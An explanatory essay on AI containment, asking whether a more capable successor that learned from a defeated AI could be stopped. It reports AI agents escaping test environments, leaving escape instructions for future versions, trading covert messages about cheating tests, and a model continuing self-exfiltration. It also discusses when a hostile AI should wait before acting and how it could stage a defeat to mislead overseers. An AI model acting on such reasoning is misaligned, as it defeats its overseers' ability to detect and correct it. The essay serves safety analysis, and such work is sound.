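# Could a superintelligence that has learned from earlier defeats be contained?

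## What containing an AI means, and how a later system could learn from an earlier defeat

AI containment means keeping an AI system from affecting the world in ways people have not allowed, whatever goals the system pursues. Researchers have argued for more than twenty years about whether it could work against a superintelligence, an AI system far better than the best people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Most of that debate concerns a first encounter. In a harder version of the problem, people have already stopped one dangerous system, and a more capable one follows that knows something about how they did it.

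*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity*, a post from the newsletter The Real AI, describes a scenario exercise in Washington, D.C., in which its writer took part. The players, who included well-known AI thinkers and former government officials, worked through a game based on *AI 2027*, a published forecast of how superintelligence might arrive. When the AI in the game went openly rogue, the players unplugged the servers in every country, which took a few months. By the end, a very capable AI was still running on a few computers, and the players had also switched off the other AI systems that might have opposed it. Afterwards, they largely agreed that they had lost. The players themselves judged that the hidden AI would win, so the game illustrates the problem but is not evidence of what a real system could do.

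Even if the shutdown had eliminated every copy of the old system, a later one might still learn a good deal about what defeated its predecessor. A developer could train a stronger model a year later on text that included news coverage of the shutdown.

In both versions, the first system is defeated, meaning that it tries to escape human control and people stop it and survive. A successor is a later, more capable system, either a surviving copy or a new model, that has access to what the defeat revealed. The worst outcome is that a successor gains a decisive strategic advantage. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) takes the term from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who uses it to mean enough technological and other advantages to achieve "complete world domination". Joe Carlsmith's *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* defines it more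 loosely as an AI's ability to kill or disempower all humans if it tries, and adds that a group of AI agents may have this ability when no single member does. A system that tried in earnest and lost did not have this advantage, but that is weak evidence about its successor, because the advantage depends on how the AI compares with everything that would oppose it, and both the AI and its opposition change between attempts.

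### Three things people call containment

Developers can restrict a system to the machines and channels they have chosen. Barrett and Baum call this confinement and give two examples: software that can only answer questions, and an AI that its developers keep wholly disconnected from the world while they test it. *Guidelines for Artificial Intelligence Containment* (Babcock, Kramar and Yampolskiy, 2017) treats "boxing", "containment" and "confinement" as synonyms for barriers of this kind.

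Hardening protects the things an escaped AI would need to seize or attack, such as weapons, power grids and networks, rather than restricting the AI itself. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, calls this resilience. His examples include autonomous machines whose hardware prevents them from running without cryptographic authorization, and energy plants that people can shut down by hand. Carlsmith similarly advises keeping the world strong enough that no single AI could take it over.

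Gruetzemacher uses "containment" in a different sense, to mean stopping a system that is already loose after a laboratory's containment has failed. This requires cutting off what the system needs to run and spread: data centers, networks, power, factories and robots. Containment succeeds if the system can no longer operate freely, even if it survives. A separate step, neutralization, must then remove the system before anyone lifts the restrictions.

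Two people can disagree about whether containment can work and both be right, because they use the word differently. One may mean that no test environment will hold a superintelligence, and the other that governments could still cut the power to the data centers. A defeat also reveals different things depending on where it happens. An AI caught inside a test environment exposes the monitoring that caught it. A worldwide shutdown publicly shows which networks governments are willing to cut and how long they take to do it.

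### How a defeat can inform a later system

The most direct way for a later system to learn from an earlier defeat is through a surviving copy of the defeated system, as in the Washington game. A backup made before the shutdown would have to find out about it afterwards.

A new system can also learn from the reports, logs and transcripts of an earlier defeat, which it gets from its training text or from files it shares with earlier systems.

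Or developers simply build a stronger system, and the old measures no longer fit it.

There is some evidence that records of earlier AI behavior reach later models. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) describes a set of language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns), trained from scratch on data that differed only in its text about AI systems. Text about misbehaving AI made the models behave worse when the researchers addressed them as AI assistants. A less controlled case comes from the system card for Anthropic's Claude 4, quoted by Simon Willison, who writes a weblog on language models. An early version of the model sometimes took on the persona of a deceptive AI from an earlier Anthropic study, probably because transcripts of that study were in its training data.

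Both results concern models imitating characters from their reading, and nobody tested whether the models could study an account of a failed escape and plan a better one. Another passage Willison quoted is closer to the route through shared files. When Claude Opus 4 believed it had already begun a viable attempt to copy itself out of Anthropic's servers, it would generally continue. Anthropic attributed this to too much deference toward its user, which in these cases was a past instance of the model.

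The number of records is growing in any case. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) reported that OpenAI models under test had broken into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. OpenAI said afterward that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the breach. The article is a public account of what the defenders learned from the incident, and later models may well train on it.

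A stronger system may escape containment that held a weaker one, even with no memory of the earlier defeat, because a countermeasure works only up to some level of ability. For their 2017 guidelines, Babcock and colleagues searched a public database of software flaws for major sandboxing products, which provide closed environments for running untrusted software. Every product they checked had had critical vulnerabilities discovered within the previous two years, at a rate that suggested many more remained. Such a flaw is present from the beginning, so a weaker system may look contained only because it fails to find a flaw that a stronger system can find without knowing the weaker one existed.

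Training can have a similar effect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review by Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, says that when developers penalize a model for evading oversight, they can end up with one whose outputs the monitor doesn't catch. A later model doesn't have to remember an earlier one being caught, because the penalties have already removed the behavior that the monitor could see.

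A system with no access to the earlier defeat is not, strictly speaking, a successor. But it poses much the same problem for people relying on the old measures, and the defeat may make their position worse by giving them confidence in whatever worked last time. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on the dangers of AI, makes this point with a military example in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026). France began building the Maginot Line in 1929, and in Yudkowsky's judgment its forts would have won the First World War easily. In May 1940 the German army came through the Ardennes forest, which French planners had expected to slow an invader for at least three days. The comparison is loose because the Germans, unlike such a system, had records to learn from and knew where the forts were. But France's mistake of fitting its defense to the previous opponent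 would have been just as damaging against an army that had never heard of the earlier war.

### From the box experiments to a definition

The older name for confinement at the source is boxing, and its best-known test is a game. In 2002 Yudkowsky was arguing with people who thought an AI would be safe in a sealed computer with one text channel to its programmers, since the programmers could always refuse to let it out. He answered that a mind well above the human level would make them want to let it out, and offered to show how that might happen by playing the AI while a doubter played the gatekeeper. They would type to each other for at least two hours, and Yudkowsky would pay if the gatekeeper refused to let him out. Nathan Russell took the bet in March for $10 and David McFadzean in July for $20, and both let him out.

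Yudkowsky then wrote rules for future games. The AI player may not offer real bribes or make real threats, the gatekeeper has to release the AI knowingly and voluntarily, and neither side may reveal anything except the outcome. He later played three more games for larger stakes and won only the first. Other people also played the game. In *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again!*, Tuxedage reported two wins, including one as the AI. *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper* is an account by a gatekeeper who gave in.

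Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence", which seems right, because the games are few, the players chose themselves, and outsiders cannot check what was said. The setup also makes escape easier in some ways and harder in others. A lone gatekeeper who has sole authority and may not walk away is easier to persuade than a committee would be, but a human player who can offer nothing real is far weaker than the AI he is pretending to be. Still, some people who were sure they would never open the box opened it for another human being, which is a reason not to rely on one person's resolve for containment. Because of the secrecy rule, each new gatekeeper could learn only who had won the earlier games, while Yudkowsky had the experience of playing them. He lost the last two anyway, so greater experience was not enough to guarantee a win.

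*The AGI Containment Problem* (Babcock, Kramár and Yampolskiy, 2016) moved the subject from persuasion toward computer security. The paper is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that can do most cognitive tasks at least as well as people. It defines containment as preventing the AI from tampering with its environment without authorization and ensuring that researchers accurately observe what happens during a test. In one hypothetical example, an AI trained to get the highest possible score in a Super Mario game exploits a bug in the game to reach the simulated console, then another bug to reach the computer running the simulation, where it might discover the internet. Its only goal throughout is a higher score. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explained the Hugging Face break-in similarly in NYU's *What Went Wrong*, saying that a model will pursue its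 assigned goal by any available means unless its training has taught it otherwise.

Several of the containment requirements that Babcock and colleagues listed in 2016 would limit learning between attempts. An AI should not be able to store information that persists from one test to the next, experiments on the same hardware should not be able to signal to each other, and developers should be able to restore the hardware to a pristine state after every test. If all these requirements were met, a copy could hardly survive inside the laboratory. But a later model could still learn from a published transcript that ended up in its training data. The 2017 guidelines came closer to addressing this problem. They noted that developers should keep certain information from the AI, and that alarm systems might have to censor the details of what set them off.

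The 2016 paper's requirements included that a container stay secure even if the AI inside turns out to be significantly more intelligent than expected. No software available at the time met all the requirements. The three researchers thought a combination of existing tools and a few new ones could, though a year later they wrote that there was no reason to think any existing sandbox would withstand a smarter-than-human intelligence.

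The other obstacle was the burden containment places on developers. Babcock and colleagues called containment light if it burdens developers about as much as adopting a software library, medium if it noticeably slows the work, and heavy if it severely limits the AI's usefulness. Letting an AI answer only a few multiple-choice questions is heavy containment. It deals with the persuasion problem, but few companies would pay to build such a limited system. Babcock and colleagues judged that light containment was unlikely to be enough for AI that can improve itself.

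Others had been more pessimistic. The 2017 guidelines quote the novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge, who thought confinement "intrinsically impractical" in the long run, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who thought intelligence inherently impossible to control. Babcock and colleagues partly agreed. They regarded containment as a temporary way to test AI systems safely until developers could build ones that did not need it.

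### Control that is costly to regain, and control that is impossible to regain

Box experiments and container designs deal with keeping a system in. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes what happens if it gets out as "loss of control", meaning that one or more AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is either extremely costly or impossible. Experts disagree widely about how likely this is. Some consider it implausible because they expect that AI will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behavior in time. Others take seriously outcomes as bad as human extinction.

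Gruetzemacher bases his whole scheme on that definition's distinction between cases where regaining control would be extremely costly and cases where it would be impossible. Governments need a response plan for the costly cases. No response plan can help in the impossible ones, so the only useful work is hardening that people do beforehand, which might move a scenario out of that group. A system is uncontainable, strictly speaking, only if nothing people could do would bring it back under control. This standard is demanding, because a system would still count as containable if people could stop it only with Gruetzemacher's most severe response, which includes shutting down power and industrial production and accepting catastrophic collateral damage.

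*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a softer definition of loss of control, in which AI systems come to operate outside human control "with no clear path to regaining control". This is probably closer to what people would know during an incident, when they could not tell whether control could be regained. A path may exist without being clear, so a loss of control in this sense does not show that the system is uncontainable.

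The Washington game suggests that timing also matters. The players said they needed months to lock things down and that by then it was too late, so containing the same system may have gone from costly to impossible while they worked. Even when containment is impossible, the amount of harm can vary. Gruetzemacher notes that scenarios of this kind will not always end in catastrophe, and a hidden copy could be impossible to remove but lack the means to disempower humanity.

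## The view that a successor which has learned could not be contained

On the most pessimistic view, stopping one dangerous AI would do little to help people stop a more capable one that knew how they had done it. The best-known pessimists are Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They are mostly concerned with superintelligence in general, not with a second encounter, but their arguments supply much of the case. Applied to a successor, it has four premises:

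1. The successor is more capable than the people containing it and finds options they have not thought of.
2. It knows which measures stopped its predecessor.
3. It can wait until it expects to win.
4. If it wins once, the contest is over.

If all four are true, people have to succeed every time against an opponent that chooses when to act and has seen their previous plan. The argument assumes that the successor wants to get out, which is fair because containment is supposed to work whatever the system wants.

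Only knowledge of the old measures strictly depends on learning from the earlier defeat. Finding unforeseen options and winning decisively depend on capability. A successor could also wait before acting without knowing about an earlier defeat, although reading about one would help it judge its own chances. Destroying every record of the first system would therefore weaken the pessimistic case somewhat, but not refute it. The records would matter most to a successor only slightly more capable than the first system, because it might be unable to invent a new approach but could avoid the one that failed.

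### Options that nobody foresaw

Anyone who could predict every move of the chess computer Deep Blue could play at least as well as it did, simply by making those moves. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), uses this to show why people can't list in advance everything a smarter system might do. It calls a system "strongly" uncontainable if the system can win with options that people could not invent and would not recognize as good if they saw them. For example, someone trying to cool a house in the 11th century would understand running river water over nearby surfaces, but a sketch of an air conditioner would mean nothing to them because they would not know the physics that makes it work.

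This is a problem for any container that relies on people reviewing the AI's proposals. They could approve the step that lets the AI out because they don't know the fact that makes that step dangerous.

However, a perfect tic-tac-toe player can only draw against a person who knows the basic strategy. *Strong uncontainability* concludes that no system can be strongly uncontainable in every domain, and that the arguments for expecting it depend on how rich and poorly understood a domain is, with human psychology as an example. A container designer would therefore try to make the AI's domain as narrow as possible. Arbital replies that every game runs on a computer in the real world, and a tic-tac-toe program that found a way to act in that world could pay a bystander to attack the other player.

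The premise is probably true of any system useful enough for a company to build, but it doesn't establish that one of the unforeseen options will work. The air conditioner works because physics allows it, and whether a system can escape a particular container depends on the container as well as on the system's intelligence. Unpredictability is not a reliable sign of superiority either. Arbital notes that a system can be less competent than a person overall and still be unpredictable, just by searching where people don't look.

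### Knowing the old measures

How much a successor gains from knowing about a containment measure depends on the measure. A monitor that checks for certain behavior is much less useful against a system that knows which behavior the monitor checks for. A successor that knows governments once cut the power to data centers still needs electricity, but it could prepare for a power cut or avoid provoking one.

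There are signs that AI systems may pass on what they learn. *What Makes a Warning Shot?* cites a letter that state attorneys general sent to OpenAI on August 3, 2026. The letter cited reporting that an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) had left instructions for future versions of itself on how to escape OpenAI's infrastructure. That account is third-hand and does not indicate that a later version read the instructions. CBS News' *The OpenAI-Hugging Face hack was just the beginning, experts say* has a better-documented example. Researchers found roughly 18,000 messages that OpenAI agents had exchanged on an obscure German wiki page, some about ways to cheat on their tests. Later models could train on these messages too.

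People have more influence over this premise than over the other three. They can keep some records secret, change their measures between systems, and hold a few measures back. Even if they did all this perfectly, the successor would be as ignorant as its predecessor but still more capable, and could still wait.

### Waiting until it can win

Yudkowsky compares the problem to trusting someone with money. A person who returns ten dollars may still steal a billion, because they can work out when stealing is worthwhile. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* similarly divides history into Before, when AI is not powerful enough to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and After, when a superintelligence would succeed if it tried. A patient system would behave well Before, so its good behavior would be little evidence of what it would do After.

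A system that cares only about winning should wait to act if *s* × *q* is greater than *p*, where *p* is its chance of winning if it acts now, *s* is its chance of lasting until a later attempt with its goals unchanged, and *q* is its chance of winning that attempt if it does. If *p* is 10% and *q* is 90%, it should wait as long as *s* is above about 11%.

That may be less certain than it sounds, since developers regularly retrain and replace their models. In the discussion of *A non-review of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, one participant pointed out that an AI with only a 10% chance of succeeding might try anyway because it expects more powerful AIs to come later. An alignment researcher in the same discussion doubted that a model would lie in wait for a later generation to act, because it would have to care only about taking over, identify with future models, and hide its intentions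 perfectly while still failing at other tasks. A model that counted its successors' victory as its own would have a much larger *s* and more reason to wait.

An earlier defeat could make a successor more or less willing to wait. Records of how badly the last attempt went should lower its estimate of *p* and make it wait. But it may also learn from those records that people delete any model they suspect, which lowers *s* and makes waiting look worse.

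Some AI safety writers have gone further and argued that there may be hardly any visible defeats. For one to happen, an AI has to be strong enough to do something frightening but weak enough to fail, and they think this range of ability is very narrow. A system within it would probably realize this and wait to become stronger. Rapid progress makes visible defeats even less likely, because if each new model is much better than the last, AIs will pass through even a fairly wide range quickly.

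How narrow the range is depends on what counts as frightening. If the AI has to conquer a country and then lose, the range may be very narrow. If it only has to alarm governments and developers, the range is much wider, and AI systems had already entered it by July 2026. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", though Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, describes the immediate consequences as limited. *Preparing for a warning shot* also finds the old assumption of a sudden jump from harmless to fatal weaker than it used to be, partly because AI abilities have turned out to be uneven, so a system might be excellent at breaking into networks but poor at planning what to do next.

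The incident shows that something alarming can happen before it is too late. It does not refute the whole argument, because the agents were looking for the answers to a test rather than trying to take over the world, so they had no reason to wait until they could take it over.

The premise that the system would wait is the weakest of the four. It requires a system that keeps its goals through retraining, judges its chances accurately, hides well and has enough time, and there is little evidence that all these conditions hold together. But if people catch and remove every system that acts too early, the remaining systems will tend to be ones that wait, even if such systems were rare to begin with.

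If the premise is false, people could expect more failed attempts before superintelligence is reached, and more chances to learn from them. It would not follow that a superintelligence could be contained, since a system that could win immediately would have no need to wait.

### Defeats that an AI stages

A patient system might also lose on purpose. Simon Lermen, who writes about AI safety, argues that an AI could stage a visible, failed takeover attempt to mislead the people who stop it.

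In his simplest example, a weak safety technique appears to prevent takeover attempts. Researchers train a model with and without a certain instruction, and the model misbehaves only when the instruction is missing. They conclude that the instruction works and keep relying on it as they make the model more capable. In another example, an AI that already has copies elsewhere stages a failure so that people will pause other AI projects. The pause holds back its rivals while the hidden copies prepare for the real attempt.

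Lermen worries more generally about experiments on a sufficiently capable AI because, unlike a falling apple, the AI could predict what people would conclude from its behavior and what they would do next, and choose its behavior accordingly.

If this happened, people would be worse off than if they had learned nothing. They would trust a measure that did not work, and a successor with access to the plan would know this. But staging a defeat is risky for the AI. It would reveal that the system is hostile, and people might respond by deleting it, halting all development or replacing every measure at once. The AI would need to predict the reaction of governments and companies quite precisely, and it would usually have to sacrifice itself for a copy or a successor. Lermen's examples are hypothetical, but people should not assume that whatever measure they were using when an attempt failed is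 what made it fail, even if the failure was not staged.

### The critical try

In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, Yudkowsky accepts that people learn from failures they survive, but argues that they may not learn enough. A critical try is an attempt whose failure would prevent any further attempt, and with superintelligence it takes place under conditions that no survivable test can reproduce. Yudkowsky is writing about alignment, but containment has the same difficulty, because people can safely test a container only on an AI that could not destroy them if it got out.

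One of his examples is Mars Observer, a NASA space probe that cost $813 million. NASA approved the mission in 1984 and launched the probe in September 1992. It lost contact with the probe 330 days later, three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterward was that fuel and oxidizer vapors had leaked through a valve, built up in the feed lines during eleven months in zero gravity, and exploded when the engine restarted.

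NASA had experience from earlier probes, its engineers could test equipment in vacuum chambers, and they knew the relevant physics more or less exactly. Yudkowsky says that without these advantages the mission would have failed much earlier. But a test on Earth could not reproduce the slow buildup of vapor over those months, and nobody could go and repair the probe.

The example shows that real experience, testing and good theory can still fall short the first time conditions change, but not how often this happens. Yudkowsky chose missions that failed, and he says that NASA's methods produce probes that succeed more often than not. The comparison with AI is also imperfect. NASA builds each probe for its mission, whereas AI developers produce a long series of models and can see how well their measures work from one to the next. But engineers understand a probe far better than anyone understands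 the inside of an AI model, and a model, unlike a probe, may have an incentive to pass its tests.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, and Carlsmith both put more weight on what people can learn from the earlier models. Yudkowsky answers that gradual change doesn't remove the gap between survivable failures and the critical try. His example is the German army, which crossed into France one battalion after another, yet the French had no time to rebuild their defenses between the first battalion and the next. The dispute is about how much of what people learn from survivable failures carries over to the critical try, and the example of a lost space probe cannot settle it.

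Yudkowsky's other space example bears more directly on off switches. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to receive software updates by radio, so that engineers could correct faults after it reached Mars. In November 1982 they sent an update for the battery software that accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, and the lander could receive no more updates. An off switch is also a mechanism for correcting mistakes, and it can't correct its own failure. Viking's mechanism was disabled by accident, but a successor that had read about its predecessor's shutdown would know which mechanism to disable.

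*A Closer Look at Before and After*, part of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that convincing a weaker AI that it had a real opportunity to take over would not adequately recreate the critical conditions. One reason it gives is that an AI that people can fool is not the AI they are worried about. Another is that being told it has a weapon is different from having built the weapon and understanding it in detail. The supplement adds that a smarter successor would probably differ internally from the AI that people had studied. Even if they completely understood the defeated system, they would need an untested theory of how such minds change as they become more capable to apply that understanding to its successor.

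The fourth premise, that one win ends the contest, is based on the idea of a critical try. It holds if "winning" means disempowering humanity, since that is what makes a try critical, but not if it means getting out of a test environment. OpenAI's agents got out of one in July 2026, and people are still building and testing AI systems. The pessimistic case therefore also has to show that escape would lead to a decisive strategic advantage, which hardening is meant to prevent.

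It also does not follow that a system must eventually win decisively. Suppose people face a series of systems, each with some independent chance of winning, and that they learn enough to reduce the chance each time. If the chances are 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the probability that people contain the first *N* systems is 1/(*N* + 1), which is 1% after 99 systems and keeps falling toward zero. If the chances instead fall as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of containing every system never drops below one half. These illustrative numbers show that steady improvement may not be enough. People have to improve quickly compared with how often they run the risk, or stop running it, which is what Yudkowsky and Soares want.

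### Whether people would use a warning

After a survivable defeat, engineers might find out what went wrong, and governments might decide to stop before something worse happened. Yudkowsky and Soares expect both responses to go badly.

*Will there be warning shots?*, from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares AI developers with NASA's engineers after the Apollo 1 fire, which killed its three crew members in January 1967. The engineers understood every component. They traced the fire's probable cause to a worn wire near a leaking coolant line, and found that the pure oxygen in the cabin had made the fire worse. Six of the seven later missions that set out to land on the moon did so. AI developers can't trace a model's misbehavior this way, because they train the model instead of designing its parts. They retrain it until the bad behavior becomes rare.

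This is broadly right, though it understates what an investigation can do. After the Hugging Face break-in, researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI working with limited records. According to CBS News, they found that about 1,200 agents had used a covert message board and that 700 of them took part in the attack. Such findings can improve monitoring and test environments, but they do not identify the equivalent of the worn wire, which is whatever inside the models produced the behavior.

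The political argument is that a warning would be unclear, or that people would draw the wrong lesson from it. An AI that is a tenth of the way to superintelligence doesn't destroy a tenth of the planet, so earlier incidents may never look proportionate to the danger. A real disaster would almost certainly involve an AI much weaker than a superintelligence. If a terrorist used one to make a biological weapon, AI companies could reply that the world needed better AI to defend against pandemics. The supplement also cites COVID-19, where the mere possibility of a laboratory leak might have led governments to ban the riskiest virus research, but did not.

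*The Lemoine Effect*, in the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, describes another way to waste a warning. The most easily alarmed person raises each concern too early and others correctly dismiss it, which makes it hard to raise again once the technology has caught up. The effect is named after Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer whom people ridiculed for saying that one of the company's AI models was sentient. Gwern, an independent writer on AI, makes the related point that calling an event a warning shot is a conclusion, not an observation. Nothing terrible has happened yet, so anyone who prefers to can call the event a minor bug.

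*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) tries to make this more systematic by listing what a warning needs in order to work. It should be likely to occur, come early enough, make a strong impression, and be sudden and unexpected. People also have to attribute it to AI, turn against further AI development as a result, and have a suitable policy ready. A pandemic that AI helped to cause would be hard to attribute to AI, because investigators often can't establish where a pandemic came from. An AI-assisted attack on power or water supplies would be easier to attribute, but the public might respond by demanding more AI for defense. The paper concludes that there may well be no warning that leads to an adequate response. However, its standard for an adequate response is high. It assumes that building superintelligence with current knowledge would kill everyone, so a response that only improved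 containment would count as a failure.

The break-in of July 2026 was a partial test of these predictions. Earlier warnings had achieved little, and Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026) reports that people often dismissed them as hypothetical or alarmist. Afterward, experts disagreed about what the incident meant. In *OpenAI says rogue AI models broke free from human control* (Ortutay, Huamani and O'Brien, 2026), Soares said people should take it as a warning not to make the models smarter. In Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack*, Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute objected to the word "rogue", saying that the models were carrying out a task OpenAI had given them and that the fault lay in how the company rewarded them.

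OpenAI's first response fits the pessimistic account well. Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026) reported that a week after the disclosure, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was in Washington pressing for the rapid release of the model that had taken part in the break-in. The Indian Express' *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control* reported that by September, Altman and the heads of Anthropic and xAI were all calling for slower development, and OpenAI had disclosed six more incidents and set up a system for reporting them. This response went further than the "collective shrug" that Yudkowsky and Soares saw after earlier warnings, but OpenAI and Anthropic were releasing their most advanced models to the public in the same month.

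## The view that mathematics rules out containment

The pessimistic case depends on disputable judgments about how a successor would behave. Some researchers think such judgments are unnecessary, because a mathematical result from the 1930s already rules out containing a superintelligence. Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, argue that "total containment is, in principle, impossible" because of limits on what any computer can work out. They posted a first version with the same proof in 2016.

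The proof is sound, but it establishes something much narrower than the title suggests.

### The halting problem

Some computer programs finish, such as one that adds two numbers, and others run forever, such as one that keeps adding one to a counter with no instruction to stop. Reading the code is often enough to tell which will happen, but not always. A slightly simplified example from *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) is a program that goes through the even numbers 4, 6, 8 and so on, and stops if it reaches one that is not the sum of two prime numbers. According to Goldbach's conjecture, no such number exists. Nobody has found one below 4 × 10<sup>18</sup>, but the conjecture remains unproved, so nobody knows whether the program would ever stop. Running it settles the question only if it does stop, because however long it has run, it might still stop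 later.

The halting problem is to find one procedure that takes any program and any input and always reports correctly, after a finite time, whether the program will stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no such procedure exists.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose somebody had written the procedure and called it Halts. A programmer could then use it to write another program, Contrary, which takes a program's code as input and runs Halts to find out whether that program would stop when run on its own code. Contrary goes into an endless loop if Halts returns "stops", and stops if Halts returns "runs forever". When Contrary is run on its own code, it therefore does the opposite of what Halts returns, so Halts is wrong about at least one program.

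Faster computers and cleverer programmers would not change this result. But it applies only to procedures meant to work for every program, and many procedures work well for a limited range of programs.

### From halting to harm

Alfonseca and colleagues show that a perfect harm checker would solve the halting problem:

1. Suppose there is a procedure, Harm, that takes any program and any input, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running the program on that input will harm people.
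2. Take any program *T* and any input *I*. Build a new program, HaltHarm, that runs *T* on *I* in isolation, where it can't hurt anyone, and then carries out an action that harms people.
3. HaltHarm reaches the harmful action only if *T* finishes. So HaltHarm harms people if *T* stops on *I*, and harms nobody if *T* runs forever.
4. Give HaltHarm to Harm. The verdict "harmful" means that *T* stops, and the verdict "harmless" means that it never does.
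5. Since this works for every *T* and *I*, Harm would solve the halting problem. That is impossible, so Harm can't exist.

Nobody has to run HaltHarm for the argument to work. It is enough to hand its code to the checker.

The step from harm to containment depends on how Alfonseca and colleagues define containment. They call a superintelligent machine containable if some control strategy stops it from acting when there is reason to predict harm, and otherwise lets it act. They also assume that a superintelligence can run any program and can harm people. A control strategy would then need a perfect harm checker, which doesn't exist.

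So no procedure can correctly judge every possible program. Any checker will approve some harmful programs, reject some harmless ones, or sometimes fail to reach a verdict. Iyad Rahwan, one of the six, stressed the last possibility in the Max Planck Society's *We wouldn’t be able to control superintelligent machines*. He argued that the algorithm would be unusable because people would not know whether it was still analyzing the threat or had stopped to contain it. That seems too strong, because a keeper could set a deadline and refuse to run any program the checker had not approved by then.

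The paper's definition of containment requires the keeper to allow every harmless program. A keeper who refuses to run anything therefore fails by that definition, despite having contained the AI in the ordinary sense. The theorem rules out a keeper who never makes a mistake, but not one who blocks every harmful program and some harmless ones too.

Alfonseca and colleagues concede part of this. They say that in the best case people would have to accept an error rate that is "arbitrarily small, yet positive". They also note that people run billions of programs on connected machines without proof that they are safe, and are confident for practical purposes that nothing terrible will happen. They doubt that such confidence would be justified with a superintelligence. Their doubt is reasonable, but it is based on what a superintelligence might do, not on the theorem.

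The proof doesn't depend on the AI being intelligent or having learned anything. HaltHarm has two instructions, and the theorem also applies to systems that have never been defeated and to ordinary office software, so it is no reason to think that a successor would be harder to contain than its predecessor. If the theorem made the successor impossible to stop, the first system would have been impossible to stop too, but people did stop it.

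### What a keeper can still do

A keeper can verify particular programs. Pérez-Acle's smallest example is the set of programs with exactly two instructions, one that loads a number and one that returns it. Every such program finishes in two steps and does nothing else, so a checker only has to confirm that a program has this form. It will be right about all of them, although there are infinitely many. These programs are useless, but some operating systems apply the same principle to real software. The eBPF verifier examines small programs submitted to run in the system's core, admits those it can prove safe and rejects the rest.

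Checking particular programs can still be very hard. Alfonseca and colleagues illustrate this with "busy beavers", the tiny programs that write the most symbols before stopping, among those with a given number of internal states. When they wrote, nobody knew which five-state program was the winner, because nobody had determined whether about 40 candidates would ever stop. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024 with a computer-checked proof. This fits the theorem, which rules out a single method for programs of all sizes but doesn't prevent people from finding the answer for one size.

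A cautious keeper refuses whatever the checker can't verify. This is safe if the checker never approves a harmful program, but it means turning away some harmless ones. Pérez-Acle shows how to construct a harmless program that any such checker will fail to approve. The program searches for proof that the checker approves of it, and does harm only if it finds that proof. Approving the program would therefore make it harmful, so the checker never approves it, the search never ends, and the program does no harm. The program is only slightly longer than the checker. Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, reaches a similar result in a different way. For any fixed checker that never wrongly approves, there is a level of complexity above which it can't certify systems even if they comply with the rules. Hasan suggests having each system come with its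 own proof of compliance.

A strict keeper turns away some harmless machines, and how many depends on the rule. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude rule, which admits a machine only if the forbidden action appears nowhere in it, on every possible machine of a few small sizes. The rule never admitted a harmful machine, but the share of harmless ones it admitted fell from 71.9% for machines with three states to 47.3% for machines with five. At present, a strict keeper would probably have to turn away every large AI model, because nobody can state "does not harm people" precisely enough to prove it of such a model. That would be a serious obstacle even if the halting problem had a solution.

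Real computers are also finite, which makes the question answerable in principle. A computer with *m* bits of memory has at most 2<sup>*m*</sup> states. If a program has run for that many steps without finishing or doing harm, it has returned to an earlier state and will repeat itself forever. This is little help in practice, because a million bits is only about 125 kilobytes, and no computer could run for 2<sup>1,000,000</sup> steps.

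A time limit is more useful because a keeper can learn whether a program does harm within an hour by running it for an hour in a closed environment. Pérez-Acle proves that no checker that is always right can be much faster than this in the worst case, because a program can run the checker on its own code and then do the opposite of what the checker predicts. In a simulation with eight checkers and time limits of up to 1,024 steps, only the checker that ran each program for the full time was right about the program built to defeat it. Every faster checker was wrong at every time limit.

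Ordinary programs are much easier to check. Among 2.2 million random programs, about 1.6% were harmful, and a test of 128 steps caught all of those whose behavior Pérez-Acle could establish. The hard cases are programs written to defeat the checker, and their author may be a superintelligence. Knowledge of an earlier defeat could help it write them, although the theorem doesn't depend on such knowledge. A successor that had the code of a fast checker could write a program that the checker was sure to misjudge, though the mistake might only be to refuse something harmless. The same knowledge wouldn't help it against a checker that approves only programs it can prove safe.

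Finally, a keeper can cut off a system's channels to the outside without predicting what the system will do. A program can't open a safe if the machine it runs on has no connection to the safe. Alfonseca and colleagues rely on this themselves in their proof, where HaltHarm runs an arbitrary program *T* that harms nobody because it is isolated. This isolation is an idealization, since *T* runs on an abstract machine. Whether anyone can isolate a real computer that well is a question of physics and engineering.

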